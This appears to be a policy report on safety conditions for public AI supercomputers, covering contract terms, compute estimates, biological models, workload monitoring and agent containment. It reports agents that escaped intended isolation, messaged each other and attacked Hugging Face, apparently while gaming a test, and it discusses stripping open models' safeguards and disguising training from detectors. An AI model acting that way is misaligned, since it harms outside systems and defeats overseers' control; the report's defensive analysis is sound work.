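Bristol could add a safety condition without waiting for Parliament. It may change its terms if it acts in good faith and considers the change reasonable, for example in response to technical or regulatory developments. It must tell users about important changes in advance, and anyone who keeps using the machine accepts them. A duty to report dangerous abilities could therefore apply to projects already running. One more sentence could extend the rule on extremist material to models trained on viruses that infect humans.

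Bristol might prefer UKRI to require reviews first. If the university acted alone, it would have to staff them, and researchers who disliked them could complain to the body that pays for the cluster. UKRI could avoid both problems by requiring the reviews in its award terms and paying for a reviewer. A test of the finished model would be harder to impose midway through a project, because a team that had not budgeted for it might have no money to run it.

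On paper, Bristol and ACCESS already have enough contractual power to impose safety conditions, and ACCESS could enforce them with less dispute over whether it had grounds to. In their published terms, they use that power for computer security, research security and legal compliance, but not to find out whether a model is dangerous.

Safety checks may be stricter in practice than the written terms require. A reviewer may have marked down a worrying proposal under the ethics criterion, or an engineer may have phoned a team about a strange job. But neither Bristol's access terms nor its acceptable-use policy requires the university to publish refusals or suspensions, or the reasons for them. UKRI is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone could ask it how many projects it has turned down or paused because of what their models might do. UKRI could also publish that number after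 each call for proposals, which would take almost no effort and would show whether the ethics criterion has ever changed a decision.

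## How much risky AI development public clusters could support

If an ethics criterion never changes a decision, reviewers may be careless, or nobody may have applied to build anything dangerous. Which is more likely depends on what users could build with government-owned chips. Governments own a small share of the world's chips, and companies are adding chips much faster than governments are. But some dangerous projects need little compute, and one compute award in Bristol is nearly enough to train a biological model the size of a leading one from 2025.

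### Who owns the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) collected public data on about 500 machines, each of which had, when it opened, at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. Companies owned less than 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in early 2025. Over the same period, the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The remainder belonged to mixed projects, including private ones that got more than a quarter of their money from a government.

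These shares are rough because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and adding one large machine could change them. The true private share is probably higher, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The trend is still much too large to be the result of gaps in the data.

In December 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that helped build the dataset, still gave 80% as its latest figure for the private share. Its newer work instead tracks who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That work has no separate figure for governments, and it counts America's national laboratories under "Other", along with smaller cloud companies and many other buyers. "Sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the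 US support or facilitate, made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI believes that companies own most of them.

Ownership is also an imperfect guide to how far access conditions could reach. Conditions on cloud vouchers would cover some of the privately owned 80%, while public supercomputers spend much of their time on climate models and physics, where an AI safety condition would be irrelevant.

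The gap is easier to see when comparing individual machines. Researchers often measure their speed in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Isambard-AI and the Swiss machine Alps use the GH200, which contains an H100-class GPU.

| Machine | Owner | AI chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Public, UK | 5,448 | About 5,400 |
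| Alps (main AI section) | Public, Switzerland | 10,752 | About 10,800 |
| El Capitan | Public, US | – | About 44,000 |
| Zhengzhou node | Public, China | 60,000 | Unknown |
| Colossus, March 2025 | xAI | 200,000 | About 200,000 |
| Colossus 2, forecast for 2026 | xAI | – | 1.4 million |

El Capitan was the largest known public AI supercomputer in March 2025, with 22% of Colossus's performance, according to Pilz and colleagues. It cost about $600 million, against an estimated $7 billion for Colossus. The Zhengzhou figure comes from Chinese state media, as reported by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The chips are Chinese-made, so the machine's speed is hard to infer from their number. The last row is a forecast by Epoch AI.

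On that forecast, Isambard-AI has about 0.4% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If it opened today, it would be too small for Pilz and colleagues' dataset. Isambard-AI draws under 5 megawatts, while the computing equipment at the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the most powerful single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a cluster that doesn't grow loses half its size relative to the record every seven months.

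### What Isambard-AI could train

The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* gives the same count of 5,448 chips, arranged in 1,362 groups of four.

The university advertises over 21 exaflops of "AI performance", or about 3.9 × 10^15 operations per second per chip. That figure is for 8-bit numbers. It is about twice the H100's 8-bit speed of 1.98 × 10^15 in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, probably because it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Training runs rarely use sparsity, and many use 16-bit numbers, which halves the speed again, to about 10^15. Dividing Colossus's 16-bit performance by its 200,000 chips gives almost exactly the same speed. The advertised 21 exaflops is therefore four times what a 16-bit training run could achieve.

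For large training runs, Pilz and colleagues assume 40% utilisation. The formula for converting GPU-hours into training compute then gives these results:

- The largest 2026 award is 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 5.04 × 10^9 seconds of chip time. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, that supplies 2 × 10^24 FLOP.
- All 5,448 chips together deliver about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 1.9 × 10^23 a day.
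- The whole machine would therefore reach 10^25 FLOP in 53 days, or about eight weeks.
- It would reach 10^26 FLOP in 531 days, or about a year and a half.

A training run on the same type of chip suggests that 40% is slightly too high. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that Swiss researchers trained a language model of that name on Alps with 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP in about 6 million GPU-hours. That is 31% utilisation, and it would be lower if the GPU-hours included failures and downtime. At 31%, the largest award in Bristol would supply about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the whole machine would need ten weeks to reach 10^25 and 22 months to reach 10^26. A team that managed to train with 8-bit numbers could get up to twice as much computation from the same GPU-hours.

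So no single award comes near 10^25 FLOP, the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The 8 million GPU-hours in the whole 2026 call would only just reach it. However, the *AI open access call* set no limit on the number of applications from one organisation, and five awards of the largest size would together reach the threshold. Winning all five would be hard, because UKRI splits the hours between separate pools of reviewers and uses a partly random draw.

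UKRI's calls don't allocate all of the machine's GPU-hours. The University of Bristol has 5% of the machine for its own use, according to Williams's talk *The Isambards* (2025). That is about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, more than UKRI's largest award. A safety question that appeared only in UKRI's application form would not cover Bristol's share.

Leading AI companies have far more computing power than public clusters. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind probably had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A company that used 1 million of them for one run, at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours. In practice it would divide them between many jobs, but because of this difference in scale, the first model with some new and dangerous general ability is unlikely to come from a public cluster.

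### General-purpose models from public machines

Two large language models show what public machines have produced so far. The first is BLOOM, which BigScience, an international research group coordinated by Hugging Face, trained in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer. The model has 176 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and training took about three and a half months on 384 chips (Le Scao et al., *BLOOM*, 2022).

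Training a language model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, therefore required about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Isambard-AI could repeat the run in about 270,000 GPU-hours, a fifth of its largest award of computing time.

BigScience's main safety measure was a licence, written by the project's own members, that lets anyone download BLOOM but forbids certain uses, such as giving medical advice or impersonating people. Such a licence gives honest companies a reason to avoid those uses, but it does little to stop someone who downloads the model anonymously.

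Apertus, released in September 2025, took about 17 times as much compute as BLOOM and about two-thirds of the EU's threshold. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, using up to 4,096 chips at once. It used more GPU-hours than four of Bristol's largest awards combined.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed personal information and toxic text from the training data, along with pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. They ran standard safety tests and tried dangerous prompts by hand, including prompts about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They found nothing they thought justified delaying the release, and they set up a public page for reporting problems. But they chose not to make the model resistant to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, because anyone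 who downloads an open model can train the safeguards away.

They present these measures as their own decisions. The operator, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), dealt with a different hazard. While the team was collecting data, internet providers complained that requests from CSCS looked like an attack meant to overwhelm their networks. The traffic came from large-scale web crawling, some of it to check whether site owners had opted out. CSCS then changed its procedures and monitoring, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). The centre had good reason to act, because a block on its internet addresses, unlike a harmful answer from a finished model, would have disrupted every other project on the machine.

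Other European groups have used public supercomputers to train EuroLLM, Teuken, Minerva and Salamandra. The Apertus team tested versions of all four on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests where a lower score means the model complied less often. EuroLLM's 9-billion-parameter version scored 6, Salamandra 14.5, Apertus 31.9, Minerva 33.9 and Teuken 45.3. These differences probably reflect how much effort each team put into teaching its model to refuse. A common safety standard across public clusters would probably have produced much closer scores.

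A model can score high without being dangerous, since a weak model may agree to help and then give useless advice. Meta's Llama 3.3, an open model of the same size as Apertus, scored 38.8 and was already available to anyone, so Apertus probably didn't give criminals anything they lacked.

A team also could not easily train a model of this size without the operator noticing. Coles and colleagues describe moving extra chips into the project's section of the machine, tracking down faults in GPU drivers and writing custom code to make part of the model run faster. CSCS also created a dedicated queue for large jobs. Engineers who work with a team for months will at least know that it is training a large language model.

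### Whether training compute tracks risk

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, made an early case against relying on training compute in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss risky systems. She noted, for example, that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model from 2023, less than a year after Falcon's release.

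Comparing parameter counts alone overstates the difference in training compute, because Meta trained the small model on far more text. At six operations per parameter per token, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the small Llama 3 about 7 × 10^23. That is still a fivefold reduction, enough that a model that needed two of Bristol's largest awards would fit comfortably within one.

Researchers disagree about how fast such savings accumulate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If a model needs 10^25 FLOP today and the requirement halves every eight months, an equally good model would need 1.25 × 10^24 in two years, which a single Bristol award could supply. If halving took 14 months, it would need about 3 × 10^24, more than a single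 award could supply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that much of the gain appears only at large scale, which would mean that users with small allocations benefit less.

Better algorithms help everyone, so a public cluster would still be behind the leading companies. That lag reduces some risks more than others. Being two years behind removes most of the risk that a model will find software flaws nobody else can find, because defenders will have had time to use the better models first. But if a model's help with making a biological weapon was dangerous two years ago, it is probably still dangerous now.

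#### Adapting a model that already exists

Fine-tuning weakens the link further, as the cheap removal of Llama 2's safeguards showed. Training Apertus's 70-billion-parameter version on another 100 million tokens would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 29 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above, which would cost less than $60 at $2 an hour. That might be enough to remove the model's refusals. The smallest allocation Isambard-AI offers is hundreds of times larger than that run would need. Coles and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be a large part of Alps's future workload.

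Most conditions on public clusters would do little to stop people from making chatbots that don't refuse requests. Anyone can make one on a rented chip for the price of a restaurant meal, or download one that somebody else has made. Forbidding this work on a public cluster would not make the world much safer, but the operator should still do so outside safety research, if only because the public is paying.

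#### Biological models

Specialised biological models are a more serious problem for the critics' opponents, because they are small compared with language models and few people have the skill to build them. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on DNA instead of text. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025), Brixi and colleagues report training the larger version, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the six-operations rule, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, only slightly more than the largest award in Bristol supplies. The developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, a precaution that no compute threshold would have required.

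The medicine team's million GPU-hours could supply about two-thirds of the compute used to train Evo 2. That is enough to train a biology model near the front of the field, although a language model trained with the same amount would be well behind the leaders. If the team included human viruses in its training data, the model might have abilities that the field's largest developers had deliberately avoided.

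Much smaller models can also matter. Training the original Evo took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, equivalent to roughly 9,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, which fits just within the access route for up to 10,000 GPU-hours. King and colleagues, in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), used fine-tuned versions of Evo and Evo 2 to design complete virus genomes, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses infect only bacteria and may one day treat infections. The team also needed laboratory skills, but the result shows that a small allocation can be enough to train the kind of model that designs a working virus.

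#### Compute for running agents

A project that trains no models uses no training compute, however many GPU-hours it consumes. Suppose a team downloads an open model and runs it as agents. 1.4 million GPU-hours would keep about 320 chips busy day and night for six months. If each chip could serve ten agents at once (an assumed figure, which depends heavily on the model), the team could run about 3,200 agents throughout that time.

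Most agent projects would be harmless, such as agents that read papers or plan experiments. Agents that search for flaws in other people's software could be harmful, depending on their instructions and on which networks they can reach. Public operators are preparing to support agents. CSCS is converting part of Alps to handle models that run continuously. 24 Chasa reports that an agent in Zhengzhou takes requests in ordinary language, then plans and runs the jobs itself.

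The funder has an advantage here over a regulator that counts training compute. The funder allocates GPU-hours, which cover inference as well as training, so a large agent project would still fall in the top tier.

#### The defenders' reply

Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), accept that training compute is a crude measure of risk but defend it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Regulators can measure compute before and during training, at low cost, and the filter leaves out nearly all small developers. Evaluators would then test the selected models, and the results, not the amount of compute, would determine what the developer has to do.

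This answers the complaint that a threshold catches harmless projects. If UKRI looked more closely at a large climate model and found no cause for concern, the climate scientists would lose only a little time. It is a much weaker answer to the problem of dangerous projects that fall below the threshold, because they wouldn't get a closer look. The original Evo, for example, would have fallen below even the lower American threshold for biological models.

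Hooker's proposals include thresholds that change over time and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. A regulator would struggle to collect information on those other signs across a whole industry, but a public funder has less need to rely on compute alone because applicants already describe their data and purpose.

### Which users, and which risks

Safety conditions could bind academics with large projects most tightly, because they would find it hardest to leave a public cluster. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be prohibitively expensive for these academics. They cite a study in which academic institutions' share of large-scale machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Users with small projects can leave more easily, because they can afford to rent the few chips they need.

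| Compute from a public cluster | Who might get it | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPU-hours (1.4 × 10^22 FLOP) | A research group or a small firm | Removing an open model's safeguards; training a biological model about the size of the original Evo |
| 1.4 million GPU-hours (2 × 10^24 FLOP) | A university team or a company | A biological model close to Evo 2 in size; thousands of agents for six months |
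| 6 million GPU-hours or more (about 7 × 10^24 FLOP) | A national consortium | A general language model like Apertus, well behind the leading companies' |
| The whole of Isambard-AI for a year and a half (10^26 FLOP) | Nobody under the present rules | A very large general model, though companies would have moved on before it was finished |

Two of these possibilities could add real danger: a biological model trained on hazardous data, and a large group of agents with access to outside networks. The data and the network access matter more than the exact number of GPU-hours. The national consortium is easier to deal with than its size suggests, because it would need months of public preparation and a government could negotiate its safety tests one by one.

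Sovereign AI expects Britain to have at least 110,000 chips by 2030. Even at today's speed per chip, together they could perform 10^26 FLOP in under four weeks. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading private machine will match 20 million H100s by then if present trends continue. Britain's chips would be about 0.6% of that, not much more than Isambard-AI's share of Colossus 2. British researchers would still be far behind the leading companies, but they could train general models large enough to fall under laws whose thresholds no project in Bristol comes close to today.

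## Whether an operator can check and contain what users run

The University of Bristol can easily tell how many GPU-hours a project on Isambard-AI has used, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether a medicine team trained its model on viruses that infect humans, or whether another team's AI agents were trying to break into a hospital's network. The usage accounts don't record hazardous data or outside network access, the two things that matter most on a public cluster.

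### One job from login to finish

When a member of the medicine team logs in to start a training job, the operator sees her account, project and internet address. The University of Bristol's terms allow extra accounts only for employees of organisations named on the UKRI award, so staff can check whether her employer is on that list. They can't tell whether she has lent someone her password, and her internet address is only weak evidence of where she is. Commercial providers have the same problem because, according to Heim and colleagues, customers can fake much of the information that identifies them.

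She then submits a script requesting 1,024 GPUs for 24 hours. If the job runs for the full time, the accounts show 24,576 GPU-hours, which could supply about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. A long training run usually takes many jobs, each continuing from the model that the previous one saved, so the operator has to add them up. Three jobs of this size would supply just over 10^23 FLOP, the threshold for biological models in President Biden's order. The operator can therefore check a compute limit easily, and users can't easily get around the check. Heim and colleagues consider it highly difficult or impossible for customers to alter billing records.

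The operator knows little about what a job does. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators of research clusters generally know only the names of the job and the program, and that users can change both. If a user wrote the program in Python, as most AI researchers do, the operator sees only that the user ran Python.

While the job runs, the cluster collects physical readings. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) contains one research cluster's records of processor, GPU and memory use, along with file-system logs and physical monitoring data. The researchers who released this data hoped it would help operators find policy violations, among other things. Network equipment can also record how much data leaves the cluster and where it goes. Bristol could use such records to enforce its rule that users send data only to approved locations, although encryption would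 hide what they sent.

When the job ends, the team has a new file on the cluster's storage. Its size roughly indicates how many parameters the model has, since 40 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 80 gigabytes. But it doesn't show whether the model can suggest changes to a virus. Once the team copies the file to its own university, Bristol can no longer see what anyone does with it.

### Recognising the software

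An operator could learn more from the program file than from its name. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, used an antivirus technique called fuzzy hashing, which gives each program a short fingerprint that changes only slightly when the program does. A classifier could then recognise a new version of a familiar program, or label a program unknown, without anyone reading the code. They tested this on scientific programs that the University of Basel had installed for its users, not on code that users had written themselves.

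SIREN applies the same idea to real jobs. Jakobsche and colleagues tried it on LUMI, a European public supercomputer with about 200 active users a month. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the tool recorded 13,448 jobs run by twelve volunteers. It also lists the Python packages that a job loads, which would at least distinguish a weather model from a language model. In this trial, users had to switch the tool on themselves, so a user with something to hide would have left it off.

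These fingerprints are well suited to checking the condition that users run only the project they described. If a climate group's account started running genomics software, staff could ask why and might discover that someone had stolen a password. But the medicine team would run the same program whether or not its training data included human viruses, so a fingerprint of the program couldn't show whether they were included.

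### Recognising training from power and chip readings

Other researchers have tried to identify AI work from its physical effects. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran well-known neural networks on a research cluster and trained classifiers to tell them apart from a minute of GPU readings. The classifiers did best with readings from the middle of a job and worse with readings from the start, possibly because all the jobs were still loading data then.

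Since then, most work has focused on telling whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one (inference). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a sensor clamped around a GPU's power cables, where the software on the chip can't falsify the reading.

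Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor differently, first recording the work an operator had declared and then looking for anything that didn't match it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in the power use of whole buildings, which rises and falls about once a second during training as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results.

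| Study | Data | Task | Main result | New or disguised work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 3,430 jobs on one cluster | Name the network, out of 26 | Up to 93% correct | The test used the same 26 networks |
| Jakobsche and Ciorba | 5,333 program files | Name the software, out of 92 kinds | 90% on a score that combines missed and wrong labels | The test included 852 files of unfamiliar kinds |
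| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | Training or not | 98.2% correct | Over 99% on a GPU model it had not seen; 43–87% on the hardest disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one GPU | Training, inference or non-AI work | 97% correct on unfamiliar AI models | 48–88% on the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours from one GPU running a small model | Declared work or not | Found all 188 hidden training episodes | Missed all 188 with one kind of flawed reference recording |
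| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centres | Training or inference | Found at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms | Caught at least 87% of day-long runs with the strongest disguise |

All of these are research prototypes. The chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari used are available on every recent Nvidia GPU, but it would take a much larger trial to show that a classifier works on other people's jobs at a busy cluster. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, with more uniform software and hardware than a real provider would see. The 2026 studies cover more hardware and include attempts to fool their own classifiers, but the researchers still ran the jobs themselves.

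Most of this research is meant for international agreements, in which an inspector doesn't trust the data centre's owner. The owner could falsify the chip readings, so Rahman and Tajdari say that an inspector would need tamper-resistant hardware that nobody has yet built for the purpose. One proposed framework, FlexHEG, would let chips prove that they had not performed certain operations, but it is still at an early design stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

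A public cluster is an easier case because the operator does the checking. Users in Bristol control their own programs but not the machine's operating system, so the university can collect the readings itself and mostly trust them. It could therefore use a method like Rahman and Tajdari's long before a treaty inspector could.

The operator of a public AI cluster would learn less from the result, however, because such a cluster exists partly to train models. The medicine team says it is training a model, and even a perfect classifier would only confirm this. Classification would be more useful for a project that was only permitted to run an existing model. If the agents project described earlier began to train a model of its own, the readings might show it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects that training and inference could become harder to tell apart as their designs converge.

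Kimpson's approach would suit a company that runs one model all day better than it would suit a research group. When the check relied on a short reference recording from a single day, it wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. A student who rewrites her program every afternoon would constantly set off the alarm. The alarm would show only that her work was undeclared, so someone would have to ask her what she had changed.

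### What a determined user can hide

Users can evade all these methods to some extent, as the last column of the table shows. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. At 69%, a team with a million GPU-hours would get only about 310,000 hours of useful training, which might deter it. But removing an open model's safeguards might take only the 29 GPU-hours estimated earlier, and a user could easily spend 95 to disguise the job. Detection is therefore least reliable for the small jobs that a compute threshold also misses.

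Another method is to repeat part of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data centres keep a register of what their chips did and let a verifier re-run some of the recorded work. If the register is accurate, the verifier can work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. A public cluster's scheduler already records most of this information.

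Bristol could choose one hour of the medicine team's training at random, ask for the code, the data and the model as it stood at the start of that hour, then rerun the training and check that the result was nearly the same. On 1,024 chips this would cost about $2,000 at the price assumed earlier, or 0.1% of the team's allocation. Unlike the power readings, the rerun would also show which data the team used in that hour. A small set of viral sequences might not appear in the hour chosen, so staff would need to check several hours to have much chance of finding it.

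### Looking at the data

The most direct way to check for viral data is to compare a sample of the team's sequences with public databases of viral genomes. A biologist could probably do this faster than an engineer could build a classifier. The staff who run a research cluster can usually open any unencrypted file on it, but Bristol's right to ask about users' data doesn't expressly allow staff to search the files.

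Commercial cloud providers can see less of what their customers run. In interviews with Heim and colleagues, six of them said that they often collected technical readings about how customers used their machines. But they typically can't inspect or keep customers' code and data, because they design their services to provide the confidentiality customers expect. Customers who rent whole machines can often install their own operating system, which may leave the provider able to see only billing records, power use and network traffic. A government that pays for cloud vouchers usually sees even less than the provider.

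Users of public clusters also have good reasons to want privacy. If staff in Bristol opened the small firm's files, they would be reading patients' notes. A start-up's code and model may be most of what it owns, and an engineer who had seen them could later join a competitor. An inspection clause should therefore specify which files staff may open, what must happen first and who may see the results. For the medicine team, the clause could limit the search to matches with a list of dangerous viruses.

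Some technical methods would reveal less. Fuzzy hashes let an operator compare programs without keeping copies of them, and ordinary chip readings don't include a model's data. With "confidential computing", a protected area of the chip could let a user prove a fact about a job without showing anyone the data, though Heim and colleagues thought this would need more development before it could verify details such as which data a customer had used. Detailed power recordings could reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which people recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals. An operator would have to guard such recordings almost as carefully as the models themselves.

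### The staff that checks would need

Someone also has to follow up the alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work as training. If the same rate applied to whole jobs, and none of the 13,448 jobs in the LUMI trial had trained a model, the operator would get about 410 false alarms in three months from only twelve users. Checking them at 20 minutes each would take 137 hours.

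Few research centres have staff available to check what users run. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) found that staff at many of the participating centres still looked through job data by hand to find faulty jobs. Those staff were looking for wasted computing time, which they know how to recognise, but they would need different training to judge whether a job was dangerous.

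The work becomes manageable if the operator routinely checks only the largest projects and those with hazardous data or agents. A round has at most eleven top-tier projects, so an engineer who spent half an hour a week comparing each one's records with its application would need less than six hours a week. A biologist might need a day or two per round to check samples of data. The remaining smaller projects would get spot checks, as Heim and Anderljung proposed, and the operator would never contact most of their users.

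### Containing agents while they run

A team can cause harm with a model it never releases. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. A condition that had to be met only before release would not have prevented this.

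Nobody has reported a similar attack from a public cluster, and OpenAI's agents were probably far more capable than anything a group in Bristol could train. But one large award would be enough to run thousands of agents on a downloaded open model, so the operator needs to decide, before the agents start, what they can reach.

Limiting network access is the operator's main tool for containing what users run. The operator could block a project's internet connections except to an approved list of sites, and record the permitted traffic at a gateway. A complete ban for all users would be simpler, but it would obstruct much ordinary research, because teams need to download software and data, and agents that read scientific papers need some access too. A team would therefore have to say in its application which sites its agents need, and staff would add them to the list.

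Isolation also has to work inside the cluster, so that agents can't open other users' files, take over their accounts or communicate with agents they should be separated from. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate, so an operator shouldn't assume that its isolation settings work. Before a project starts, an engineer could test them by trying to reach a forbidden site and another project's storage from inside the restricted area, and repeat the test whenever the network changes.

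Containment has a large advantage over most other conditions because the operator applies it directly. Bristol has to ask questions and check the answers to learn whether the medicine team used viral data, but it can stop a project from contacting a hospital's computers by blocking the connection, whatever the project's team says or intends.

Incident reporting still depends on someone noticing. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If OpenAI had been required to report within 24 hours of discovering the cause, it could have complied and still told nobody for a week after the attack ended.

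A public operator should therefore give outsiders an easy way to report suspicious traffic and keep network records long enough to trace it. The Swiss centre CSCS learned from internet providers' complaints that the Apertus team's web crawling was causing trouble. The user's contract could also require the team to report suspicious behaviour by agents, even when it isn't sure anything has gone wrong. Bristol could then cut off the project under its existing terms.

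### Which conditions an operator can verify

With today's tools, an operator can verify conditions on how its machine is used much better than conditions on the model trained on it.

| Condition | Can the operator verify it now? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only named people use the account | Mostly | Identity checks and login records |
| The project stays below a compute limit | Yes, for compute used on the cluster | Scheduler accounts, added up across jobs |
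| The team runs only the described project | Partly | Program fingerprints, spot checks and questions |
| The training data excludes dangerous viruses | Only by examining data | A right to inspect, and a biologist |
| Data goes only to approved locations | Yes, for the first transfer | Network records |
| Agents can't reach outside systems | Yes, if staff test the limits | A restricted network |
| The team reports incidents | No, though a missed report may come to light later | Records and a contact for outsiders |
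| The model passes a safety test | Not from system records | Evaluators with access to the model |
| Users don't misuse the released model | No | Control over access, for example through an API |

System records can't replace the specialists who would test the medicine team's model and judge its answers. Heim and colleagues note that unless a provider sees a customer's code or data, it can't even confirm that the customer ran a particular test.

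The operator can still make the test harder to skip. The contract could require the medicine team to keep its model on the cluster until evaluators have finished, and Bristol could block large transfers from the project in the meantime. The rule would have to cover every version the team saved during training, because a nearly finished model might be just as dangerous. Engineers would probably notice an 80-gigabyte file leaving the cluster, but a team could move a small model unnoticed. Bristol's present terms limit when it can halt transfers, so UKRI or the university would need to add this power before the project began.

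## What safety conditions on public money have achieved in other fields

If UKRI wrote a duty to test dangerous models into its award terms, the medicine team could comply, move its work to a commercial cloud, or describe the work so that the duty seemed not to apply. Operators of public clusters have too little experience with such duties to know which response is most likely. But American biologists have worked under safety conditions attached to public money since 1976, and chip manufacturers have more recently accepted security conditions in return for very large grants.

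### The rules on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s researchers at Stanford developed a way to insert foreign DNA into bacteria. A panel of prominent scientists warned in 1974 that some of the resulting molecules could be hazardous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines in 1976. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission to regulate the work instead, but major scientific organisations campaigned successfully against his bill, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that other federal bills failed partly because the guidelines seemed to be working. The guidelines still do not have the force of a regulation, but NIH makes them a condition of its grants.

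An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply NIH's guidelines to all such research it conducts or sponsors, whoever pays for it, so a researcher can't avoid the rules by getting a company to fund an experiment. If a project breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end funding for that project and for other recombinant DNA research at the same institution. It can also require the institution to get NIH's approval before each new project. Because one laboratory's violation can lead to other laboratories losing their grants, a university has a strong reason to supervise its staff.

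Bristol's access terms cover only what users do on Isambard-AI. If UKRI copied the NIH rule, a university that accepted GPU-hours would have to review every model its staff trained on dangerous viral data, including models trained on rented chips. The medicine team could then avoid review only by leaving the university, perhaps to form a company.

A local institutional biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution, reviews the research. The care it demands depends on the organism. NIH sorts organisms into four risk groups, from those that don't make healthy adults ill to those that often kill and usually have no treatment. The researcher makes a first assessment, and the committee then considers what the experiment would do to the organism. The size of the grant is irrelevant, so a cheap experiment on a lethal virus gets a strict review. NIH also relaxed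 the rules as scientists learned more. By 1987, only about a sixth of the research originally covered by the guidelines still needed a committee's approval before it could begin.

### Whether institutions complied

That figure comes from *Biotechnology* (1987), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO surveyed the heads of all 312 registered committees, and 261 replied. It found that the committees had generally complied with the guidelines, and 87% of respondents at public-sector institutions thought their committees spent about the right amount of time on reviews. These were the reviewers' own opinions, though, and GAO did not ask the scientists who had to wait for approval.

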